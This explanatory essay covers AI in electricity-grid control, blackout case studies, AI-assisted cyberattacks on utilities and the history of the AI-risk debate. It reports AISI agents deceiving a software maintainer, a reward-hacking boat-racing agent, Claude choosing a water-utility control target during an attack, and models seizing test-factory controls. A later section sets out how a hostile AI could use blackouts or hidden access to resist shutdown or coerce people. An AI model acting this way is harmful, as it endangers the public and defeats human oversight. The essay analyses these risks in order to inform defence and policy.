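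Some faults are hard to detect with ordinary equipment. A broken power line lying on dry ground may carry too little current to trip a circuit breaker but can still start a fire or kill someone. IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, a report by engineers who specialise in protecting grids, lists the use of neural networks to detect such faults as an emerging application, along with early warning of voltage instability.

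*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by Texas's main grid operator, ERCOT, describes using AI to advise human operators, who still make the decisions. It says machine learning can give them real-time recommendations that help them decide faster and with better information. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), about trials at the largest grid operator in the United States, is more cautious. It says the technology's enormous potential "will not be fully realized overnight" and lists five requirements a company must meet before it can deploy AI and keep it working.

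AI could also speed up the checks behind the N-1 rule. Suppose a grid has 10,000 components and each power-flow calculation takes a tenth of a second. Checking the loss of each component takes about 17 minutes on one computer, but checking every pair of losses takes almost 50 million calculations, or 58 days. A neural network trained on solved cases can estimate the answers much faster, and exact calculations can then check the cases that look worst. But if the network wrongly estimates that an unusual case is safe, that case won't get an exact check.

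Automatic switching gives AI the most direct control over the grid, but it is the least used application. PNNL, a US government laboratory, has worked on a system called HADREC that applies deep reinforcement learning to emergency control. Such a system trains on simulated emergencies to learn which actions keep the grid stable. It could act within the few seconds that matter, but its training depends on which emergencies its designers choose to simulate.

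The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* claims that AI has become "integral" to how the US energy sector plans, operates, monitors and defends its infrastructure. This is plausible if forecasting and monitoring count, but the page promotes a government programme, and its claim does not necessarily mean that AI operates the switches.

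A forecast can cause harm even when the system that makes it doesn't directly control the grid. In an Australian case described below, bad forecasts went straight into the software that schedules power stations, and the grid's frequency changed within minutes.

### Learning to Run a Power Network

Much of the public evidence on automatic switching comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French transmission operator RTE began in 2019. The competitions are about relieving overloaded lines by changing which lines connect to each other inside a substation. Electricity divides among all the routes open to it, so one line can overload while another has room to spare. Operators can change those routes by switching the connections. Switching costs almost nothing, whereas paying one power station to produce less and another to produce more is expensive.

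Contestants wrote agents that ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps. At each step, an agent could rearrange a substation, reconnect a line or adjust power stations. If a line stayed overloaded for several steps, the simulator disconnected it, and its power moved to other lines, which might then overload too. A run ended early if the grid collapsed. Even a grid with 36 substations had tens of thousands of possible rearrangements, and the benefit of a change might appear only hours later.

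*Winning the L2RPN Challenge* (2021) describes the agent that won Deunsol Yoon and colleagues a round of the competition in 2020. The agent intervened only when a power line came close to its limit. It then chose a layout for the grid and worked out the switching needed to reach it. This simplified learning because different sequences of switching can lead to the same layout. The agent avoided a blackout in every test scenario.

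RTE made the next round harder, and Antoine Marot and colleagues describe the results in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021). In one track, a simulated opponent disconnected lines at unpredictable times. In the other, the grid had 118 substations and the share of renewable power varied. An agent scored 0 if it did no better than leaving the grid alone, 80 if it survived every scenario, and up to 100 if it also cut costs.

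A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks. The team first narrowed the possible actions to a small set of useful ones. A neural network then proposed actions from this set, and the agent tried them in a simulation before choosing one. The team trained the network by making many random changes to it and moving it towards the changes that kept the grid running longest. The agent scored roughly 60 against the opponent and 25 on the larger grid. Even the best agent let some simulated grids collapse, and it did much worse when both the size of the grid and its mix of power changed.

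The competitions show that a program can learn to find useful switching actions that are hard for people to find. They are weak evidence about safety in a real grid, because a failed run had no real consequences, the agents could rely on their measurements, and five-minute steps leave out anything that happens within seconds. In 2021, RTE also asked agents to warn an operator before losing control. The agents could give only a limited number of warnings, so they could not protect their scores by raising the alarm constantly.

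### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Just after 12:33 on April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. A panel of 49 experts investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of failures in controlling voltage rather than a single cause. AI did not cause the blackout, and the Spanish government's inquiry found that hackers did not cause it either, as reported in Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

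In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth between regions of the grid. Operators in Spain and France stopped these oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, because the voltage had sometimes been low during the oscillations.

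The voltage began to climb again at 12:32. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that many wind and solar plants made this worse because Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts (MW) would absorb only 10 units at 50 MW. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW in total, so they absorbed less reactive power when the grid needed them to absorb more.

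At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 MW near Badajoz, and within another two seconds 928 MW in several provinces. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was falling out of sync with the rest of Europe's, and two seconds later the last alternating-current lines to France disconnected.

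Only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch in the rest by hand and did not have time. Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, but some power stations only had to stay connected up to 435, which left very little margin for error. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten disconnections broke the rules. Some plants disconnected instantly during a brief rise in voltage, when they should have stayed connected.

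The panel recommends that operators automate their shunt reactors. This is a good argument for automation but not necessarily for AI, since a device that connects a reactor whenever the voltage passes a set level could do this. AI might have been more useful earlier in the day. The voltage had been varying more than usual since about 9:00, so a program that recognised the pattern could have had hours to warn operators. The kind of agent RTE tested would have been too slow to stop the final collapse, which was shorter than the time between two of its moves.

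### Conditions unlike the training data

A learned system is most reliable in situations that resemble its training data. *Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure*, a 2024 assessment by the US Department of Energy, lists unintentional failures that include extrapolation, or applying a model outside the conditions it learned from. For example, when lockdowns closed offices and factories in the spring of 2020, models that had learned how much power people use on a normal weekday predicted too much demand until forecasters corrected them.

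An error in a demand forecast is usually small enough for reserves to cover. An error during an emergency could be much worse, because severe emergencies are rare and the next one may be unlike earlier ones. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the Iberian collapse was the first in continental Europe to involve a cascade of disconnections along with rising voltage. A system trained only on records of earlier European blackouts would have had no example of this.

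Conventional software failed in the same way. As the frequency fell (to 48 Hz, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*), relays in both countries began to disconnect customers, as designed. Engineers had intended these defences mainly for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers helps when the only problem is too little power, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage. Power Magazine reports that the defences met the requirements but could not stop the collapse.

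The engineers' rules are easier to check than a neural network. Anyone who reads them can see that they respond to frequency and not to voltage, so an investigator could have found the gap before the blackout. A neural network might respond better to a situation its designers never thought of, but they would find it hard to predict whether it would. They could test it in simulations of many more emergencies, including some that have never happened. This helps only if the simulator is accurate, and the panel found that even the behaviour of small rooftop solar systems needed urgent study.

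### Corrupted measurements

Any control system that works as designed can still do the wrong thing if its measurements are false. On April 21, 2025, a power station unit in New Zealand disconnected and the grid's frequency fell below 49.25 Hz. The unit had a Buchholz relay, which detects gas or a surge of oil inside a transformer, both signs of a fault. The relay had probably signaled a fault that did not exist. According to the Electricity Authority's *System Operator UFE causation report*, the owner's investigation found that moisture had probably got into the relay's terminal box and let current reach the contact that shuts down the unit.

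Other automatic equipment limited the damage. A high-voltage cable link between the North and South Islands had been carrying 50 MW south. It reversed and carried 170 MW north, so the north gained 220 MW. This worked because the link responded to the grid's frequency, which was measured separately and correctly.

False data can also disable the software that operators use to understand the grid. On August 14, 2003, hours before the largest blackout in North American history, the regional coordinator in the American Midwest was running a state estimator. This program combines thousands of measurements, some slightly wrong, into the most likely picture of the whole grid. It had the wrong status for one line, so its results were inconsistent. An analyst corrected the problem but forgot to turn the automatic updates back on. When someone restarted them, another line's status was wrong. The US-Canada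 Power System Outage Task Force, which investigated the blackout, found that the coordinator did not have a working picture again until about 16:04, two minutes before the cascade became unstoppable.

The state estimator's equations did not balance, which at least showed that something was wrong. A neural network given the same false status might have produced a believable answer. Engineers can reduce this danger by checking an AI's output against the laws of physics. If the estimated power flowing into a substation does not equal the power flowing out, the software should reject the estimate.

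Measurements also fail fairly often without causing a blackout. Grid operators collect measurements and send commands through a system called SCADA. WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch* mentions that AEMO, the operator of Australia's main grids, listed 18 incidents involving a SCADA failure in just under three years. An AI that works only when every measurement arrives would therefore fail regularly.

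### Operators who trusted a silent alarm

The 2003 blackout is also the clearest case of people trusting software too much. Its causes included overgrown trees, poor planning and a failed alarm program at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. The alarm program was conventional software, not AI. Its manufacturer later traced the failure to a bug that occurred when two parts of the program tried to change the same data at once.

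The alarms stopped working at 14:14, but the operators did not know. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated limit. The operators normally relied on alarms to detect such events, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. Neighbouring companies phoned to ask about disturbances, but the operators saw nothing wrong on their screens and discounted the calls. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that the servers had failed and restarted them, but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

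At 16:06 another major line disconnected. Within about seven minutes the failure spread through much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and some 50 million people lost power. The task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the cascade by disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed. Unlike the Spanish operators, FirstEnergy's staff had time to act, with nearly two hours after the alarms failed, but for most of that time they did not know they needed to.

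An AI adviser could cause the same kind of mistake less obviously. An alert operator might eventually become suspicious of a dead alarm system's silence, but a forecasting or advisory program can keep producing plausible numbers after its inputs have gone wrong. The longer the program has been right, the less reason operators have to check it and the less practice they get at working without it. ERCOT argues that recommendations help people decide faster in critical moments, but this also leaves them less time to notice a bad recommendation.

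Operators can also come to trust a program too little. Suppose an AI checks every five minutes for a fault that occurs once every 100 days. It catches 99% of real faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other checks. Over 100 days it would make 28,800 checks and raise about 288 false alarms for each real fault. Operators would soon learn to ignore it, even though the manufacturer could truthfully call it 99% accurate. A useful detector for rare events needs an extremely low rate of false alarms, or a second, independent test before it alerts anyone.

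### Many sites failing alike

The N-1 rule protects a grid well if components fail one at a time, but software can make many sites do the same wrong thing at once.

Many wind and solar farms in Australia send the grid operator, AEMO, forecasts of how much they will be able to produce, and some buy these forecasts from the same company. On August 19, 2025, a software update at one provider wrongly set the forecasts for 34 plants to zero between 11:45 and 12:15, according to an AEMO finding quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (2025). AEMO's system then scheduled the plants to produce nothing. The grid ended up with about 1,550 MW too much power, which implies that plants kept generating while others increased their output to replace them.

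The frequency rose to 50.21 Hz, just above the normal limit of 50.15 Hz, and accounts of the event report no resulting outages. According to WattClarity (2025), the problem ended after the provider withdrew its forecasts for the affected plants and AEMO's system fell back on its own. AEMO didn't say in its finding whether the provider's software used AI, and an ordinary program could have failed in the same way. But forecasting is the most common use of AI in grids, so a faulty update to a learned model could cause the same problem.

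Plants that share a software supplier are more likely to have wrong forecasts on the same day. Suppose each of 34 plants has a 1% chance of a wrong forecast on any day. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten or more plants are wrong on the same day is about one in a trillion. If all 34 use the same software and it fails on 1% of days, they are all wrong together about once every 100 days. The average is 0.34 wrong forecasts a day in both cases, so a plant owner would see no difference in reliability, and only the grid operator would have a reason to care about the shared software.

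A similar weakness in much smaller equipment contributed to the Iberian blackout. Data from two manufacturers showed that rooftop solar systems disconnected as the voltage on the main grid rose. Grid operators could not see or control most of these small systems, which together added to the imbalance. Power Magazine also reports that some conventional generators seemed to be using their manufacturer's default voltage-control settings, which did not make full use of what the rules required. A setting that is harmless at one site can endanger the grid when hundreds of owners leave it unchanged.

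AI could increase this risk if many companies buy the same model, because the copies would share its blind spots. Separately trained models would help only partly, since they may have learned from the same historical data. The Australian fallback worked because AEMO had its own forecasting system. A second system costs money, and a company may be tempted to drop it after the better system has run for several years without failing.

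Engineers can also set fixed limits on an AI, with simpler equipment blocking any command that would overload a line or push the voltage too high. These limits work even when the AI is wrong, and they are the best protection against a single faulty controller. But they have to suit the whole grid as well as the equipment they protect. In Spain, relays disconnected plants one after another to protect them from high voltage, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained. If hundreds of plants ran the same faulty AI, limits that simply disconnected each plant could bring down the grid in much the same way.

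## Do language models add to the danger to grids and other control systems?

Whether an LLM can act depends on what people connect it to. Someone who worries about AI in power grids but not about chatbots is comparing software built to operate equipment with an LLM that only produces text. The same LLM can be harmless at one company and able to stop the pumps at another that has connected it to the pump controls.

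### Agency and direct control

A system can have a lot of agency and little direct control, or the reverse, which gives four combinations.

| | Little direct control | A lot of direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Low agency | An LLM pilot in California that finds documents for grid operators | An automatic grid controller that adjusts power stations every few seconds |
| High agency | GPT-6.2 Astra attacking a simulated company network | AI models that took over the controls of a test factory |

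The usual comparison of a chatbot with grid software covers only the top row, where neither system has much agency. The grid software is clearly the more dangerous of the two because only it can act. The comparison leaves out systems that can both plan and act.

Booz Allen, an American consulting company, built the test factory in a laboratory from hundreds of real devices. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), the models met all eight of the company's attack objectives. In one run, a model got from outside the network to the factory's controls in just over 16 minutes. In the last test, the models took control of a robotic arm and moved it.

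Booz Allen's rules required a person's approval before any physical action, so the models had direct control of the factory's computers and its operators' screens, but not of the arm. Without that rule, the same models would have had direct control of the arm too. Similarly, an LLM agent in a grid control room is an adviser as long as a person approves each command it sends to a switch. If its owner removes the approvals, it belongs in the bottom right of the table.

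Agency makes direct control more dangerous because an agent can respond to obstacles. An automatic grid controller that receives a false measurement keeps making the same kind of adjustment within fixed limits. In Booz Allen's test, firewalls and other defences slowed the models, but the models often found another route. Limits built into the equipment had some effect. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and on one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely.

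### LLMs in control rooms

Grid operators have so far used LLMs for modest tasks. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the grid for about 80% of the state, has to review requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot that uses an LLM to help with these requests. Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) presents the pilot as the first use of AI by a US grid operator. That can be true only of generative AI, because operators already used neural networks to produce forecasts.

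The software mostly reads documents. In an example from Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, an operator has 200 planned outages to evaluate, and the software picks out the three most important documents and the relevant paragraphs in them. It makes no predictions. GovTech reports that it can also compare a request with earlier ones involving the same equipment and flag a mismatch.

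Even a program that only finds documents can contribute to a blackout. Suppose two lines serve the same city, and an old report warns that they must never both be out of service on a hot day. If the software ranks that report fourth and the operator reads only the first three, the operator may approve work on both lines at once. OATI, which makes the software, accepts in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a single wrong recommendation can lead to an outage.

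*eGridGPT* (2024) describes a more ambitious prototype from a US national laboratory, an LLM that assists grid operators. According to Global Transmission's *NERC's eGridGPT model*, it interprets live data, simulates the effects of different decisions and recommends one, but the operator makes the final choice. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a related tool that helps with alarms and runs on the operator's own computers. Such a tool might have helped in Ohio in 2003, when staff took silent alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. But if it left an important alarm out of its summary, staff could make the same mistake again.

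In *Enhancing LLMs for Power System Simulations*, Mengshuo Jia, Zeyu Cui and Gabriela Hug measured how often LLMs get grid simulations right. They gave a model software that looked up instructions and returned error messages. With this help, the model completed about 97% of tasks in a widely used power-flow program and 93% in a less familiar one. The models they tested without it, including GPT-4o, completed fewer than 30% of the complex tasks.

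A 97% success rate is impressive for a research assistant but low for a control room. If an operator asks for 20 studies in a shift and failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. An obvious failure, such as a program that crashes, delays the operator by a few minutes. A study that runs correctly on the wrong assumptions is dangerous, for instance if it treats a power line as in service when the line is out.

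The models in that study are from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. Majumder, Dong and colleagues (2024), including engineers from a grid operator and a utility, explored what GPT models of the same period could do for the power sector. Co-author Le Xie told Harvard's engineering school that an LLM could be a co-pilot but was "not a pilot yet".

LLMs are also poorly suited to the fastest decisions. After a large power station fails, automatic controls have a few seconds to respond, and a model that writes out its reasoning could use up that time before sending a command. If grid operators give LLMs direct control, they are more likely to start with slower work, such as maintenance schedules and switching plans, which people have time to check.

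### Farm machinery that stops working

An LLM can also affect equipment through the code it writes. In Noahpinion, Smith writes that nearly every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in rich countries runs on software, and he expects AI to write all of this software before long. An AI could then stop the machines by sending out a malicious update, breaking into them or erasing their programs. Smith thinks people would begin to starve within a few weeks and civilisation would fall soon afterwards. He compares this to E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which most of humanity starves when the machine that looks after everyone breaks down.

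The danger would be greater if few people could still repair the code. Smith cites an experiment by Anthropic in which software developers learned to use a new set of programming tools. Those with AI assistance scored 17% lower on a quiz about what they had just used. The quiz came minutes after the work, so it is weak evidence about skills over ten years, but the result fits his worry that people who never write code will not be able to fix it.

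Because Smith expects many competing AIs, he does not put this scenario at the top of his list. If the AI that writes code for tractors turned against people, they could ask another company's AI to repair the damage. He concedes that the AIs might all refuse to help, or that the hostile one might lock people out of the machines.

His timetable also looks too fast. The world usually stores enough grain for three or four months, and many farmers in poor countries use little machinery. A country could lose much of its crop if its harvesters stopped for two weeks at harvest time, but the same fault in winter would do no harm. The best reason to take the scenario seriously is that many machines can share a supplier. One faulty update in Australia accidentally set the forecasts for 34 wind and solar plants to zero. An ordinary mistake in code written by an LLM could likewise stop thousands of tractors,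 even if the model had no goals and was no longer running.

A smaller attack hit the food supply in October 2026. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that somebody changed the defrost settings on refrigeration equipment at more than 700 retail sites in France over two days. The attack destroyed food worth tens of millions of euros. Proto Thema's *Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές* reports that temperatures in some cases rose from −27°C to more than 50°C, and the French newspaper Le Monde counted at least 15 fires. The attackers also reached cold stores for donated blood, but alarms alerted the staff in time to save it.

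France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The attack shows that one group can damage food at hundreds of places at once, but people chose the targets, and shops could replace the food. It is unclear whether AI helped the hackers. ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* reports possible links between their tools and servers that run Claude, but says nobody has shown that the hackers used the model in the attacks.

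### Simulated attacks

AISI, the British institute whose agents deceived a software maintainer in July 2026, has measured how well models attack practice networks. One of these networks, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. Another network, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control equipment.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the parts that resemble an ordinary office network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version then completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10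 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

AISI next built a harder test, Zero Energy, with a security company's help. It simulates a commercial research firm, not an energy company, and has many of the protections a careful firm would use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months building the test, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

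The result is strong evidence that models can solve unfamiliar security problems, but weaker evidence about what they could do to a real utility. No human defenders were watching the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. On the other hand, AISI did not test how much more a skilled person could achieve with the models' help.

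Causing a blackout also takes more than a stolen password, because an attacker has to understand a physical process to damage it. Frenos, a company that sells industrial security testing, examined whether models could plan such attacks. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best downloadable model did so in 36%. The researchers gave the models information about simulated targets, and some plans left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. Frenos says the study does not show that AI can choose a target and carry out an attack without human direction.

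Users can remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download. On AISI's short computer security tasks, GLM-5.2, a downloadable model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February. If that gap lasts, defenders have only a few months after a powerful commercial model is released before a similar one arrives that its maker cannot control.

### Attacks on real utilities

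The best-documented case of AI helping to attack a utility took place in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations, including a water utility serving the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, says that Claude did most of the technical work. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment, but while exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server connected to the control systems, identified it as an important target, and tried and failed to get in. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the equipment.

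Claude sped up the attack and also suggested a target that the attacker had not been looking for. The suggestion is an example of what Barandiaran and Almendros call midtended agency, in which a technology helps someone form an intention. But the attack needed no new techniques. Dragos says that AI did in hours what would once have taken days or weeks, and that the company had seen no real attack in which AI disabled infrastructure by itself.

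Other attackers have since made more direct preparations to attack control systems. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, reports that US agencies warned in August about AI-written programs aimed at a widely used type of Siemens industrial controller. The agencies called the threat active but judged that the attackers were probably still exploring and preparing. IntelFusions reports that an Iranian group known for attacking such controllers now runs AI tools on its own servers. The researchers who found this had not linked those servers to the French refrigeration attack.

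Attacks have also caused physical damage without any publicly known use of AI. Help Net Security reports that in the six months before October 2026, attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. The attacks known to have used AI have not damaged equipment. The evidence that LLMs could soon make utilities less safe is stronger than the evidence that they already have.

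Many utilities are easy targets even without LLMs. In *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, Hammer summarises official records on attacks in the United States and finds that they succeeded through basic mistakes such as unchanged passwords. Attackers who took over a water station's controller in Pennsylvania in 2023 did little harm, because the staff disconnected it and ran the station by hand. Hammer also reports that no cyberattack has blacked out the US grid. LLMs therefore add most to the danger where security is weak and attackers used to lack time or expertise.

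### How bad a blackout could be

Long blackouts kill people through heat, cold and the failure of equipment they depend on. Researchers who compared death records in New York City estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 deaths there. In February 2021, a winter storm left millions of Texans without power, some for days, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two thirds of them from cold. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, parts of Puerto Rico had no power for most of a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people died in the five months after the storm than normally would have, or about one in every 1,100 residents. That figure includes deaths from the hurricane itself.

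Snyder's *Time To Get Prepared?* quotes an estimate by GovAI, a research organisation, that a cyberattack on part of the US grid could leave 100 million people without power for a week and cost $100 billion, or $1,000 per person. GovAI considers smaller attacks more likely.

Blackouts spread less far when grids are separate or can disconnect from each other. The eastern United States, the western states and most of Texas have separate grids whose generators do not turn in step, so a fall in frequency in one does not spread to the others. When the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in 2025, the lines to France disconnected and nearly all of Europe kept its power. An attacker who wanted a worldwide blackout would have to disable many grids with different equipment. LLMs could reduce the work each attack takes, and shared software could give the attacker one way into many grids.

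Engineers can restart a collapsed grid in stages. Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and fans, so operators begin with a few that can start alone, such as hydroelectric plants, and use them to start larger ones. They reconnect customers in small groups so that demand never exceeds supply, and join the restored areas once their frequencies match. Spain received power from France and Morocco while it restarted its grid in 2025. In Ukraine, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015, and workers restored it within about six hours by closing switches by hand.

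Physical damage would take much longer to repair. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a replacement can take more than a year to arrive. If an attack destroyed many of them, a blackout could last for months, and utilities might not have the fuel or staff to make repairs.

The most extreme estimate in public debate comes from a 2008 congressional hearing. A congressman described a novel in which an electromagnetic attack destroys the US grid and 90% of Americans die within a year. William Graham, who chaired a commission on such attacks, replied that this figure was in the correct range, although he acknowledged that no country of that size had lost its infrastructure before. His answer to a question about a novel is poor evidence for a precise figure. Even if the figure were right, the disaster would be in one country, and the rest of the world could survive it.

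The case that grid failure alone could cause human extinction is very weak. More than 600 million people have no electricity at home, and people lived without it for nearly all of history. A worldwide blackout that lasted for years could kill a large share of humanity, because today's population depends on modern farming and transport. But some people would survive and could rebuild, unless something stopped them.

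### A blackout as part of a takeover

A hostile AI might stop engineers from restoring power because, unlike a storm, it could attack again whenever they made repairs. Baum lists breaking into critical infrastructure among the ways an AI could gain control of the world. A blackout could slow down the people trying to switch off the AI, or cut their communications. An AI could also threaten to cause a blackout unless people met its demands.

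An AI that attacked the grid would endanger itself, because data centres need enormous amounts of electricity. Smith thinks an AI could safely do without people only if it controlled everything needed to reproduce itself, from mines and chip factories to robots. He considers this some way off because robots are still fairly primitive. Until then, an AI that wanted to survive would have good reason to keep the grid running, so a threat or a short local blackout is more plausible than a permanent collapse.

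An AI could also gain access to a control system and wait. According to Hammer, US agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years so that they could disrupt services in a crisis. Hidden access is valuable only to an attacker who plans to use it later, such as a government or an agent with a persistent goal.

People might also voluntarily hand control of the grid to AI, as in Baum's scenario of gradual takeover. The grid would keep working, but the danger would be that nobody could run it without AI.

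People who think infrastructure can recover from failure are right about nearly all the blackouts that seem likely. Their argument assumes that engineers can reach the equipment, understand it and repair it without opposition. An AI takeover could make any of these impossible, but the AI would need much more than access to a grid, and nothing in the attacks of 2026 comes close to that.

### Rules for AI in control systems

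The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. A program that monitors water pressure to prevent accidents would count, but one that only searches documents probably would not. Companies that make high-risk systems have duties that include assessing the risks, keeping records and allowing for human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a month before, the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

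In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries published guidance on AI in industrial control systems. It advises companies to keep people responsible for safety, to make sure equipment can run without the AI, and not to let LLMs make safety decisions. Following this guidance would keep LLMs out of the bottom right of the table, but it is not binding.

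Regulators can fine companies that break North America's binding reliability standards for the main power grid. The cybersecurity standards have no separate rules for AI, but they cover any computer whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. An LLM that could open and close major switches would fall under them, but one that helps to plan next month's maintenance might not, even though its mistakes could also cause an outage. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes a voluntary US Department of Energy platform where utilities can upload a model, attack it to look for weaknesses and compare the result with other models.

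Water utilities, which attackers disrupted repeatedly in 2026, have much less protection. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and without computer staff. Hammer reports that more than 70% of the systems inspected between September 2023 and May 2024 violated basic federal security requirements.

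## How did language models change what the AI-risk debate is about?

Once people had LLMs to examine, the main question in the AI-risk debate changed from whether dangerous AI was possible to how companies should train, test and restrain the AI they already had. People arguing about whether an AI could break into a water utility can now cite test results and incident reports, whereas before 2020 they had to reason about an imagined system.

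### Before 2020

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canada's parliament that he was already worried about extinction when he discovered deep learning in 2012. He feared superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people at nearly every kind of thinking. He hoped experts had good reasons not to be concerned, but found that nobody was really thinking about it. For most of his time in the field the topic was taboo, and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

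Those who did raise AI risk argued about imagined agents such as Omohundro's chess robot. In 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and others warned that AI might one day outsmart financial markets and develop weapons that people could not understand. Critics often replied that this was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a comparison that Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) attributes to the AI researcher Andrew Ng.

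Some researchers began to look for small versions of the problem in programs they could run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that he got involved in such work as early as 2016. A favourite example was a program that learned a boat-racing game through reinforcement learning. Its designers rewarded it for points and expected it to win races, but it circled, hitting the same targets, and never finished.

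The boat did what the paperclip argument predicts, since it raised its score without doing what the score was meant to reward. But it could not affect anything outside the game, so a sceptic could dismiss it as an amusing bug. Krueger remembers other researchers at conferences in these years being polite about his subject but showing little curiosity about it.

### Alignment becomes practical work

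GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do many things, but getting it to do them took skill. Researchers used the word "alignment" for the work of making such models do what users asked, though it had mostly referred to giving powerful agents safe goals. Alignment became a way to make a better product. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

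According to Krueger, professors who had told their students that alignment was a waste of time accepted it as a central technical problem within a few years. Most of the people who took it up did not think it was related to extinction. Krueger had mixed feelings about its popularity because he thought the methods in use did little to make AI trustworthy. A model trained on human ratings may learn to please its raters, but that is weak evidence about what it will do when nobody is checking.

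A participant in *Questions for old LW members*, a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, complains that "alignment" is still ambiguous. It can mean making AI safe in any way, or making an agent safe by giving it human values. People who say alignment is going well and people who say it is going badly can both be right, because the first group may mean that chatbots follow instructions and the second may mean that nobody knows how to give safe goals to a system more capable than its makers.

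Another participant recalls that older posts mostly argued over whether certain things were possible, such as an oracle that was not an agent, or a "box" that could keep an AI from affecting the world. This participant thinks the people who feared AI won all of those arguments, which is too generous to them. The argument about boxes lost much of its practical importance because companies connected their models to the internet, but this did not settle whether a boxed AI would have been safe.

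Concern about extinction also spread among researchers before ChatGPT came out and before the open letters and headlines of 2023. From 2021, and especially in 2022, Krueger noticed established AI professors coming to him with serious worries and asking what they should do. The models' abilities had evidently changed some experts' minds.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the letter, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

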